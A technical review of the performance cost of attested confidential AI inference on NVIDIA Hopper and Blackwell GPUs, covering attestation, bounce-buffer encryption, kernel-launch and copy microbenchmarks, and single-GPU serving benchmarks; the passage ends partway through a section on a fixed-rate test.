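# Performance Overhead and Deployment Cost of Attested Confidential AI Inference

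## How confidential inference works and where it can lose time

Confidential inference runs an AI model on someone else's computer without letting that computer's owner read or alter the work. Inference means using a trained model to produce an answer from a prompt. Encryption usually protects data while it crosses a network or sits on a disk, but on an ordinary cloud server the prompt, the answer and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are unencrypted in memory during the computation. An administrator can copy them, and so can an intruder who takes over the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

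A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-enforced area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide TEEs on server CPUs that are large enough for a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. No TEE prevents the operator from switching the machine off.

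Large models run on GPUs, but for years the protection did not extend beyond the CPU. NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, extended it to the GPU in 2023 with its Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation (B200 and B300). The GPU setting is called confidential mode, or CC mode in NVIDIA's documents. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University analyzed the H100's version in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and they stress that it cannot operate without a confidential VM on the CPU side. The VM and GPU form one protected area, but the connection between them is untrusted, and most of the lost time comes from moving data across it.

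### What a user learns from attestation

A remote customer cannot see whether the operator has turned on any of these protections. In attestation, the hardware provides evidence by signing a report on what it has loaded, and a remote party checks the report before sending anything private.

The evidence comes in two parts. The CPU's part covers the confidential VM and carries a signature that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. It includes a cryptographic hash of the software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit does. The GPU's part is a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into every GPU during manufacture, and that the GPU derives the key that signs the report from this secret and measurements of its firmware. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component, and identifies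 the driver and firmware versions. A program called the verifier then follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. It also downloads the reference values for the reported versions and compares the hashes, and the GPU fails the check if any of them don't match.

If everything matches, a chatbot user knows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode is working with a genuine confidential VM, and that the VM started from software with a particular fingerprint. Developers can also start the GPU in a debugging variant of this mode, with its performance counters open. A GPU in that state fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's driver release notes (2025).

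The fingerprint's value depends on what the user knows about the software behind it. If the provider publishes its server code, an outsider can build it, compute the hash and confirm that the running version is, say, the one that keeps no logs. Otherwise, a matching hash shows only that the software has not changed since the last check. The GPU's records cover firmware and configuration but not the AI model, so the user can be sure of the model only if the software in the VM checks the weights before loading them. When a model works as an agent, calling other tools to complete a task, the user's documents can stay inside the protected area, but any search query or e-mail the agent sends out reaches an operator whom the attestation does not cover.

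The check also benefits model owners. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the usual sequence, in which the VM receives the key that decrypts the weights only after the verifier has accepted the evidence. A company can therefore place a secret model in a data center it does not own.

### A request on an ordinary server

Suppose a user pastes a long contract into a chat window and asks for a summary. A serving program on the CPU, such as vLLM or SGLang, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes the request alongside those of other users. The number of requests in progress at once is called the concurrency. The GPU does almost all of the arithmetic, and the CPU directs it over a link called PCIe.

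*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes this traffic. Verma and Drean write for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. The CPU writes commands into a queue in its own memory, and the GPU fetches them by direct memory access, without the CPU's help. The GPU fetches the tokens the same way. The most common command is a kernel launch, which starts one function on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. A single pass through the model can take hundreds to thousands of launches.

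Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the GPU reads the whole contract at once and produces the first token of the summary. This takes a lot of arithmetic and keeps the GPU busy. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for the tokens it has read, the GPU stores them in the KV cache, which is normally in its own memory. During decode, it produces the rest of the summary one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The user experiences prefill as the time to first token and decode as the time per output token, which is the average interval between tokens after the first.

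In each decode step, the CPU sends control data to the GPU, the GPU runs all the model's layers, and the new token returns to the CPU, which can then prepare the next step. Each step involves little work and can take only a few milliseconds, so even a short wait noticeably slows decoding. Serving programs use CUDA graphs and asynchronous scheduling to avoid such waits. A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernel launches once and replays it with a single command. Asynchronous scheduling, also called overlap, lets the CPU prepare the next step while the last token is still on its way back.

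### The same request in confidential mode

In confidential mode the GPU may no longer read the VM's memory. The CPU blocks it, as it blocks every other device, and whoever controls the host could in any case record what passes over PCIe. The workaround is the bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory outside the VM's protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper, set out the principle: anyone on the machine can get at this memory, so data may enter it only in encrypted form. The contract's tokens then travel like this:

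1. The NVIDIA software inside the VM encrypts the tokens and attaches an authentication tag, a code that exposes tampering.
2. It writes the result into the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted data across PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the tokens and places them in a protected region of GPU memory, where the model can work on them.

The summary returns by the same route, one token at a time. The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker records a message and replays it later, the receiver rejects it because the authentication tag doesn't match the current count. The driver and GPU establish the keys in a handshake at startup. Gu and colleagues list 32 keys for the H100's copy engines alone, because each of the eight engines has a separate key for each combination of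 direction and software privilege level, of which there are two each. The CPU encrypts the VM's own memory with a different mechanism and different keys, a distinction that *PipeLLM* (2024) also draws.

Every transfer thus involves an extra copy, plus encryption or decryption on a CPU core. Sources disagree somewhat about which bounce buffer is used. Verma and Drean mention the one built into the Linux kernel, SWIOTLB, as an example. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at Confidential.ai, another seller of confidential inference, put probes on a machine with B200 GPUs for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They found that the kernel's buffer handled disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic. While 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the VM, they recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption routine of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. The calls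 covered 8.44 GiB, about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the buffers that NVIDIA's driver manages. An operator who enlarges the kernel's buffer should therefore not expect faster GPU transfers.

Commands need protection as well as data, so the driver encrypts and signs all command buffers and kernels before they cross PCIe, according to NVIDIA's introduction to confidential computing on the H100. This adds a fixed delay to each kernel launch, however little work the launch starts. On Blackwell, the added delay is several times the normal launch time. It is unclear which part of the GPU is responsible. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, a microcontroller that manages the GPU's resources. Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the part of the driver in the operating system's kernel, whereas launches run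 mainly through a separate, closed-source part of NVIDIA's software. They guess that another security processor, SEC2, is involved. Without public specifications from NVIDIA, outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

Crossings of the CPU-GPU link take up a larger share of the time in decode than in prefill. A long contract contains little data but requires a lot of arithmetic, so the crossings add relatively little to prefill time. In decode, they recur for every token. High concurrency helps by spreading the fixed overhead of each decode iteration across many users. CUDA graphs also help, because a replay crosses the link once, where separate launches would cross it hundreds of times. The KV cache causes no PCIe traffic while it stays in GPU memory, but a server that moves it to CPU memory to save space has to encrypt it on the way out and decrypt it on the way back.

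Losing the overlap between CPU and GPU work can cause a delay out of proportion to the data involved. On an ordinary server, the CPU requests the copy of a new token and continues working without waiting for it. Verma and Drean observed that in confidential mode, the same request can block the program that issued it until the token has passed through the bounce buffer. The token is tiny and takes almost no time to decrypt, but the scheduling program can't prepare the next step while it waits, so that step isn't ready when the GPU finishes the current one. NVIDIA describes the same effect and has helped to change serving software to avoid it.

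### What is encrypted on Hopper and Blackwell

Both generations use the bounce buffer, although a newer standard, TEE-I/O, may eventually remove it. The two generations differ in how they treat NVLink, the direct link GPUs use to exchange partial results when a model is too large for one GPU.

| Location of the data | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory of the confidential VM | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
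| PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through the bounce buffer | Encrypted, through the bounce buffer |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Not encrypted; a firewall keeps the host out | Not encrypted; a firewall keeps the host out |

The row on GPU memory is contested because sources disagree about whether data there is encrypted. If it were, the GPU would have to decrypt it, which could slow every read of the weights. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but they don't include GPU memory among the encrypted boundaries to which they attribute overhead. Verma and Drean write that data in GPU memory is unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell.

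The white paper and the work of Gu and colleagues support Verma and Drean. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypting data as it enters and leaves the GPU, which decrypts what it receives before processing it. They mention keys for encrypting "GPU memories" once but describe no mechanism for it. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works on them. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 confirms that the chip's memory "is not encrypted", because it shares a package with the processor and NVIDIA considers it safe from everyday physical attack tools. NVIDIA does not promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the memory.

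The GPU uses access control to block the host from the protected region of its memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the registers by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register window from the host. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a value, compared with 0.02% with it on, when nearly all the rest returned zero. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used the protected region, any attempt it makes to access memory outside that region causes a fault. Because none of this requires the GPU to encrypt anything as it computes, arithmetic and memory reads run at normal speed.

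Some of the confusion may come from the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory on separate chips. The card encrypts traffic to that memory, according to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes. The notes contain no such statement about the B200.

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one confidential VM. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but the mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, so someone able to tap those links could read or alter the traffic. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink, but software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release still limited a confidential VM to one Blackwell GPU. In a later post on the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption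 on a newer driver.

The PCIe entry also has an exception. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found unencrypted message headers and queue positions in the shared memory. An attacker on the host could use them to track the pattern of activity, and might be able to reorder or repeat some commands, but could not read their contents. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### Paying at startup and paying continuously

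Attestation and encryption take time at different moments. At startup, the host switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware then wipes the memory and turns on the firewall, the driver and the GPU agree on keys, and the verifier checks the attestation report. Programs can use the GPU only after these steps. The firmware wipes the memory again at shutdown.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup that adds no delay to individual requests. Although NVIDIA sells the chips, its claim follows from the design, because generating a token doesn't involve checking the attestation report. Attestation can still happen more than once. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation in its release notes, a cautious client may want a fresh check before sending its first prompt, and a service that often starts new machines repeats the whole procedure each time.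 Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or VM startup, so their figures don't include the time either takes.

Encryption, by contrast, adds delay for as long as the model runs. On Blackwell, NVIDIA identifies two sources of this delay: slower submission of work to the GPU and lower bandwidth between CPU and GPU. It says slower submission is often the larger source for inference. When a server splits a model across several GPUs, the traffic between them also adds delay.

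### How to count the loss

Published figures for this continuing cost use several yardsticks. The most useful for planning is throughput loss, the share of a server's normal output that disappears when protection is on:

throughput loss = (speed with protection off − speed with protection on) ÷ speed with protection off

The percentage of throughput lost depends on which rate is the denominator. If a server falls from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, the loss is 15.1% of the original rate but 17.8% of the lower one. The gap widens as the loss grows. For a small model on one B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it, a loss of 33.5%. They report this as 1.50×, which could be misread as a 50% loss. In their timings, protection added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.51-millisecond decode step, which made the step about 50% longer and reduced throughput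 by about a third.

Overhead also looks larger when it is reported as added delay, because an increase in delay can exceed 100% and a throughput loss cannot. In one of Verma and Drean's tests, with a single request on eight B300s, the time per output token rose by 118%, while decode throughput fell by 48%. Estimating the loss by inverting the delay would have given 54%, so measured throughput is better than a converted figure when both are available.

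The measured overhead also depends on which protections are turned off in the baseline. Tinfoil and Confidential.ai both used an ordinary VM with the GPU's confidential mode off, so the difference they report includes the overhead of the CPU's memory encryption as well as that of the GPU's confidential mode.

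## Measurements of single operations between CPU and GPU

A microbenchmark is a small program that repeats one operation many times to measure how long it takes on its own. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) identifies encrypted transfers and slower kernel launches as the main sources of overhead in confidential mode on the H100. Four groups have timed one or both with microbenchmarks. Three sell confidential computing, and the fourth is a university laboratory.

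### Arithmetic on the GPU

With protection on, the GPU calculates at almost exactly its normal speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured multiplication of 8,192 by 8,192 matrices on a B300. The GPU performed 1,573.70 trillion operations per second with protection off and 1,569.81 trillion with it on, or 0.998 of normal. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, which sells confidential computing, then recorded 96,000 multiplications in a single CUDA graph, so that the CPU had nothing to do between them. The run took 7,029 milliseconds without protection and 7,038 with it.

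*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, University of Virginia, 2025) reports a similar result on an older GPU, the H100. Across a collection of standard GPU programs, the time the GPU spent executing each kernel rose by 0.48% on average.

It is slightly less clear whether protection slows reads and writes in GPU memory. In a test on 1 GiB of data, Yin and Wang measured 3,156 GB/s without protection and 2,879 GB/s with it, a loss of 8.8%. The loss is unexpected, because the GPU protects its memory with a firewall rather than encryption. A real loss of that size would slow decode, which spends much of its time reading weights. But the 96,000 multiplications also read 6.4 GB of weights from GPU memory, and they hardly slowed down. The B300 figures come from single runs, so the drop may be noise.

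Confidential mode greatly slows kernels that use unified virtual memory (UVM), which gives the CPU and GPU a shared set of addresses and moves data between them when one side needs it. In confidential mode, each move requires encryption, and the kernel waits for it to finish. Yang and colleagues found that kernels using UVM in this mode took 189 times as long on average as ordinary kernels without protection. With protection off, UVM kernels took 5.3 times as long as ordinary ones. A program can avoid this slowdown by copying its data to the GPU before starting a kernel.

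### Large copies

Copying between CPU and GPU is far slower than normal. The table gives the rates for large transfers.

| GPU | Direction | Protection off | Protection on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | CPU to GPU | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| H200 | GPU to CPU | 55.1 GB/s | 10.4 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | CPU to GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | GPU to CPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
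| B300 | CPU to GPU | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s | Verma and Drean |

At these rates, 60 GB of model weights would take about one second to reach the GPU normally and five or six seconds in confidential mode. The newer GPU gains very little. Yin and Wang also measured 11.5–11.7 GB/s on an RTX PRO 6000, a much cheaper card, so the protected path seems to be the limit rather than the GPU.

Running several copies at once, which is how programmers usually speed up copying, doesn't help in confidential mode. On the RTX PRO 6000, Yin and Wang measured 4.9–5.0 GB/s however many CUDA streams (separate queues of work for the GPU) they used. More CPU threads don't help either. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s to the GPU with both one and four threads, 7.8 GB/s with eight, and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

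Using more CUDA contexts does increase the transfer rate. A context holds everything a program has set up on the GPU, and a process normally has one. When Yin and Wang opened several in one process, the combined rate on the RTX PRO 6000 rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. Separate processes, each with its own context, also reached 35 GB/s. On the B300, the best result with several processes was 34.2 GB/s to the GPU and 40.0 GB/s back, or 62% and 70% of the normal rates.

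Yin and Wang conclude that the path between the confidential VM and the GPU is serialized. All copies in one context share a small, fixed set of secure copy channels and run one after another, even when the program asks for them to overlap. Each new context adds capacity. Asad and Grunseid recommend spreading transfers over several GPUs because extra threads do not help, but they tested a single context, so they would not have seen the gain from adding contexts on one GPU.

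NVIDIA's documents partly support this explanation. In its *Secure AI Operations Guide*, NVIDIA (2025) attributes the maximum number of contexts to a system-wide limit on secure copy channels. The first Hopper release allowed 18 contexts, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Gu and colleagues found that each channel keeps its own message count, which would make it hard to process two messages out of order. But nobody outside NVIDIA has observed the channels directly, and Yin and Wang infer the queue from the transfer rates.

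The university tests on the H100 support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues divided transfers of 512 MB and 1 GB among up to 64 streams and tried to run kernels during the transfers. Adding streams hid some of the copying time, but the benefit was smaller in confidential mode, especially when the kernels were short.

### Pinned memory

Pinning memory, a second standard technique, can also be counterproductive. An operating system may normally move a program's data in memory, so a GPU can't safely fetch it directly. Programmers therefore ask for pinned memory, which stays in one place. Copying from ordinary (pageable) memory usually takes longer because the driver first has to copy the data somewhere fixed.

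Verma and Drean found the order reversed on a B300:

| Memory on the CPU side | Protection off | Protection on | Share of speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s | about 20% |
| Pageable | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s | 78% |

Confidential mode blocks direct transfers, which explains why pinned memory loses its advantage. It doesn't explain why pinned memory is *slower* than unpinned memory, since both now need encryption and a bounce buffer. Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not optimized pinned transfers.

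According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, the CUDA library normally encrypts the data itself, but the UVM driver does this for memory that the program requested as pinned. NVIDIA's operations guide supports this account. It notes that in the multi-GPU mode on Hopper, the system reports pinned memory as managed, which is CUDA's name for memory under UVM. Pinned and unpinned memory therefore go through different software, and one route could easily be slower. No published test has isolated the difference.

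Yang and colleagues found that pinned and pageable transfers on the H100 ran at nearly the same speed in confidential mode, with a maximum of 3.03 GB/s, so they did not see a reversal. Both results are reasons not to rely on pinned memory for speed, but whether pageable memory is faster probably depends on the driver and the machine.

### How much the cipher matters

Yin and Wang tested whether encryption on the CPU causes slow copies by disabling some of the processor's encryption instructions. Without the basic set, AES-NI and PCLMUL, the combined rate in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirms that the CPU encrypts the data and needs hardware help to do so at a reasonable speed. Disabling only the wider versions, VAES and VPCLMUL, which process more data per instruction, reduced the rate by just 3.4%. If encryption had been limiting the transfers, removing its fastest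 instructions should have reduced the rate much more.

However, 40.4 GB/s is well above what a single context can reach, so this test measured many contexts at once. For one context, the cipher appears to matter more. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of their CPU could encrypt at up to 13.9 GB/s, while large copies ran at about 10 GB/s and the encryption library kept one core about 77% busy. On the H100 system the two rates were even closer, at 3.36 GB/s for encryption on one core and 3.03 GB/s for the copy. Yang and colleagues had fixed that CPU at 2.1 GHz, which lowers both rates. The encryption software may also affect speed. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it uses faster instructions.

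A faster cipher could thus speed up a large copy in a single context, but it would do very little for decode, which transfers tiny amounts of data. In a decode test on a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption took only 0.5% of CPU time.

### Small copies and calls that block

At the end of each decode step, the server copies the new tokens back to the CPU, which is about 512 bytes for 128 requests. Transferring this much data at 10 GB/s would take only 0.05 microseconds, so the time per copy depends on the fixed overhead of making a copy rather than on the transfer rate.

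Yin and Wang copied 32 bytes from a B300 to the CPU. Each copy took 17 microseconds normally and 40 in confidential mode. With sixteen streams, the time per copy fell to 13 microseconds normally but only to 39 in confidential mode. The H200 showed the same pattern, with confidential copies taking 35 microseconds with one stream and 34 with sixteen.

Asad and Grunseid's B200 results suggest a similar fixed overhead per copy. At the 0.13 GB/s they measured for 4 KB copies, each copy takes about 31 microseconds. At the 1.86 GB/s they measured for 64 KB copies, each takes about 35 microseconds, only slightly longer for sixteen times the data. They attribute the fixed overhead to 3–6 microseconds of cipher setup, but the encryption library used only about 9% of a core in both cases, which leaves most of the 31 microseconds unexplained. Staging the data and communicating with the driver are more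 likely causes than the cipher.

The CPU also has to wait for these copies. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, has a standard method for requesting a copy and continuing immediately. When Yin and Wang used it in confidential mode, PyTorch accepted the request, but the program stopped until the copy had finished. This agrees with what Verma and Drean observed on their own machines. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, pinned memory on multi-GPU Hopper systems carries a flag that makes copies synchronous, meaning that the program waits for them.

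On the H100, Yang and colleagues found that allocating GPU memory and allocating pinned CPU memory each took 5.7 times as long as normal, and freeing memory took 10.5 times as long. A program that allocates its buffers once and reuses them incurs this delay only at the start, instead of at every step.

Yin and Wang also estimate that setting up each copy takes about 330 microseconds, which is hard to reconcile with the 40 microseconds they measured for a complete 32-byte copy. They inferred the higher figure from timings and a profile of a running server, without tracing the driver or the GPU's copy engines. It may include work that the simple test avoids, such as allocating memory. The 40-microsecond figure is safer to use for a copy into an existing buffer.

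### Kernel launches

Launching a kernel costs several times as much in confidential mode. The table shows microseconds per operation.

| GPU | Operation | Protection off | Protection on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Launch one kernel | 3.45 | 15.7 | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Wait for the GPU, without a launch | 1.62 | 1.67 | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Launch one kernel in a long series | 7.4 | 26 | Verma and Drean |
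| B300 | Launch one kernel and wait for it | 14 | 55 | Verma and Drean |

Waiting for the GPU takes no extra time on the B200, so the whole increase comes from the launch. Asad and Grunseid label their launch result "3.5×", which is the added time divided by the normal time. The total launch time is about 4.6 times the normal time.

Even with protection off, launches on the B300 took twice as long as those on the B200. The two groups used different machines and test programs, so it makes more sense to compare each confidential figure with its own baseline. On Hopper, Verma and Drean found smaller increases of about 2.0 times for a launch in a series and 2.6 times for a launch and wait, compared with 3.5 and 3.9 times on the B300.

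The overhead also depends on the number of GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid assigned all eight B200s to one confidential VM, it rose to about 31 microseconds per launch. Verma and Drean saw a jump in overhead between one GPU and two on Blackwell, but not on Hopper. They could not explain the jump, but they found that most of the added time came from setup before the encryption, not from the encryption itself.

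Yang and colleagues examined what the CPU does during a kernel launch on the H100 and found that confidential mode adds calls to allocate a bounce buffer and convert private memory into shared memory. Both require the confidential VM to contact the hypervisor through Intel's TDX software, which is slow. Launches took 1.42 times as long on average, and 5.31 times as long in the worst program, which had only ten launches. The first launch of a kernel was much slower than later ones, so the average slowdown is greatest in programs with few launches. The time for a repeated launch is more relevant to a model server, which runs the same kernels for hours. It isn't clear whether the same calls to the hypervisor explain the 12 microseconds on a B200.

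### From launches to a slower token

These launch times lead to a simple estimate of how much confidential mode slows decode:

added time per step = launches per step × extra time per launch

throughput loss = added time ÷ (normal step time + added time)

Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program, cc_probe, to check the idea without the complications of a real server. It imitates one decode step for eight requests, with 181 kernel launches (five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers, plus an output layer) and a small copy back to the CPU at the end. They ran it on a B200 in eager mode, where the CPU launches every kernel separately, and in graph mode, where a single CUDA graph covers the entire step.

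| Mode | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager, 181 launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41× |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04× |

The GPU did the same arithmetic in both modes. Replacing 181 launches with one reduced the throughput loss from 58% to 3.4%. This is strong evidence that launches can add substantial overhead and that CUDA graphs can remove nearly all of it.

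The formula itself is less accurate. An extra 12.25 microseconds for each of 181 launches comes to about 2.2 milliseconds, but the eager step grew by 3.7 milliseconds, or 20.5 microseconds per launch. Evidently, either the launches in the probe took longer than those in the simpler test, or something else in the step also slowed down.

The formula can also overestimate the loss, because a CPU can often launch the next kernel while the GPU is still working on the current one. In cc_probe, each kernel kept the GPU busy for about 14 microseconds. That is long enough for a normal launch, which takes 3.45 microseconds, but not for a confidential one, which takes 15.7, so the GPU has to wait. If each kernel had taken 100 microseconds, the CPU could have finished even the slower launches before the GPU ran out of work. Yang and colleagues saw this on the H100, where programs with long kernels lost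 little time overall although each launch took longer.

Asad and Grunseid then applied the formula to a real server, in the small-model run on one B200 that lost about a third of its throughput. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and vLLM served it with a batch of eight requests. Servers like vLLM often can't record a whole step as one graph. In this case vLLM split the graph at every attention layer, which left many separate launches. The calculation goes as follows:

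- A normal step takes 4.51 milliseconds.
- About 185 launches at an extra 12.25 microseconds each add 2.27 milliseconds.
- The confidential step should therefore take about 6.78 milliseconds. The measured time was 6.79, a throughput loss of 34%.

Asad and Grunseid obtained the figure of 185 launches by dividing the measured gap by the extra time per launch, so multiplying the two will always reproduce the gap. They write that the probe predicted the penalty "to the submission", meaning to the exact number of launches. They also say that 185 matches the number of pieces in vLLM's graph, but they report no separate count. If each launch had taken an extra 20.5 microseconds, as in cc_probe, the same gap would have implied 111 launches.

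The eager-mode run of the same model has the same weakness. Throughput fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second, so each step took about 30 milliseconds longer. At 12.25 microseconds per launch, that delay would require roughly 2,500 launches per step. This is possible for a model of this size without graphs, but again nobody has published a count. Until someone counts the launches and predicts the delay in advance, the formula remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the server's lost throughput.

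It is still useful for seeing how the loss changes with the workload. Suppose the added time stays at 2.28 milliseconds. As the normal step gets longer, the share lost to protection falls:

| Normal step | Step in confidential mode | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.51 ms | 6.79 ms | 34% |
| 10 ms | 12.28 ms | 19% |
| 15 ms | 17.28 ms | 13% |
| 25 ms | 27.28 ms | 8% |
| 50 ms | 52.28 ms | 4% |

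Steps take longer when the server handles more requests at once or runs a larger model, and less time on a faster GPU. If the GPU finishes the arithmetic in half the time but launches take as long as before, a larger share of the step is lost to them. Yin and Wang give this as the reason the same fixed delays cause a larger relative slowdown on Blackwell than on Hopper. The slower launches that Verma and Drean measured on Blackwell would increase the difference.

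### Where the measurements disagree

Some of the numbers conflict even within a single paper. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s for large confidential copies in one test and 3.5 GB/s from CPU to GPU in another, against 51.6 GB/s without protection. They don't explain why the two tests differ. Yin and Wang measured 11.5–11.7 GB/s for one context on the RTX PRO 6000 in their sustained test, but only about 5 GB/s in the test with several streams. The way a program requests its copies can evidently change the rate by a factor of two or three, so anyone planning a deployment should measure copy rates with their own software.

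The usual timing tools are also unreliable in confidential mode. NVIDIA's guide calls the standard CUDA timer inaccurate and recommends against using it. Asad and Grunseid saw it return negative times, so they used a clock on the GPU or measured the total running time. Detailed profiling requires the debugging variant of confidential mode, which slows the system further. Yang and colleagues used that variant for their H100 tests, so their launch times may not exactly match those on a production machine. Leftover state on a GPU can also distort results. In one early run, Asad and Grunseid measured 16% overhead on a workload whose true overhead, measured after a clean restart, was 2%.

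A microbenchmark measures the overhead of one operation, but a server's performance loss also depends on how often it performs that operation and whether the GPU has other work in the meantime. Both can differ greatly between two servers running the same model. This is the main limitation of microbenchmarks, and better timers would not remove it. Yin and Wang, for instance, ruled out launches as the cause of the loss in their own vLLM tests and blamed small copies instead. Only experiments on complete servers can settle that dispute.

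## Benchmarks of model serving on one GPU

A serving benchmark sends requests to a complete model server and measures how fast the answers come back. Testers run the same load with protection off and then on to find the throughput loss. Published losses range from zero to almost 60% for unmodified serving software on a single GPU.

The tests in this section keep the model in GPU memory and move little or none of the KV cache out. A server that has to move more data may lose far more performance. *PipeLLM* reports an 88% drop in performance on an H100 when a 66-billion-parameter model did not fit in GPU memory and its weights had to be loaded from CPU memory.

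### Results on Hopper

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran three models on an H100 and an H200 with vLLM 0.5.4 and concluded that the overhead is below 7% for most requests. For an 8-billion-parameter model handling one request at a time, the overhead was 6.8% on the H100 and 8.8% on the H200. With as many requests as the GPU could handle, it was 3.2% and 7.5%. Three of the five authors worked at Phala, and the companies io.net and IOG gave a grant.

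A 70-billion-parameter model lost at most 2.3%, and on the H100 it ran very slightly faster with protection on, which must be noise. This result is a poor guide to large models today because the model ran so slowly. Compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on one GPU, it produced only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 400 milliseconds. Protection had added about half a millisecond per token to the small model, a delay that would be too small to notice in a 400-millisecond step. Large models now run much faster. In a test by Verma and Drean, a 31-billion-parameter model on a B300 gave each of eight users about 70 tokens per second.

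*Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, found a similar range of losses on an H100, from 4.4% to 7.5%, with Llama 2 7B and vLLM 0.8.5. The loss fell as batches and prompts grew. The researchers rented one confidential and one ordinary machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so differences between the machines could explain part of the loss. Intel supported the work and supplied hardware, and it sells CPU-based protection that the paper compares with NVIDIA's.

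*Here is a GIFT* (2026) presents a system that keeps users' data apart inside one model server. The paper compares it with ordinary serving software run on an H100 with protection on and off. The system was up to 3.2% slower than unprotected vLLM and up to 1.7% slower than protected vLLM. The ratio of these relative speeds suggests that protection slows vLLM by about 1.5%. The same calculation gives 4.4% for DistServe, a research server. Both figures are estimates, because the two maximums may come from different workloads.

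Two other studies from 2026 found much larger losses on Hopper. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla subsidiary, tested a Google Cloud machine with one H100. At the highest load they tried, Mistral 7B lost 14.3% of its throughput and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 16.8%. They don't name the serving software.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a throughput overhead of 35–63% for Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 8 bits per weight. The tests used an H200 and version 0.17 of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. The team comes from TU Dresden, the confidential-computing company Scontain and the cloud provider STACKIT. Their percentages appear to use the confidential speed as the denominator. With 64 requests at once, the reported overhead was 35.0% and the interval between tokens grew by 35.2%,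 whereas a 35% loss of throughput would have made the interval about 54% longer. On that reading, the loss is about 39% for a single request and 26% for 64. This conversion is an inference, because the chart caption describes a different denominator. The server was also a pre-production system, which may not perform like one on sale.

### The Mozilla test at a fixed request rate

Wang and colleagues also sent requests at a fixed rate, which was 10 per second for Mistral 7B. The model's average time to first token was 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it, an increase of 21.8%. These figures need careful interpretation because even the unprotected wait is too long for a chatbot.

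The server was overloaded at 10 arrivals per second. In a second experiment, the testers kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever another finished, and the server completed at most 1.54 requests per second. At 10 arrivals per second, the queue therefore grows by more than eight requests every second.

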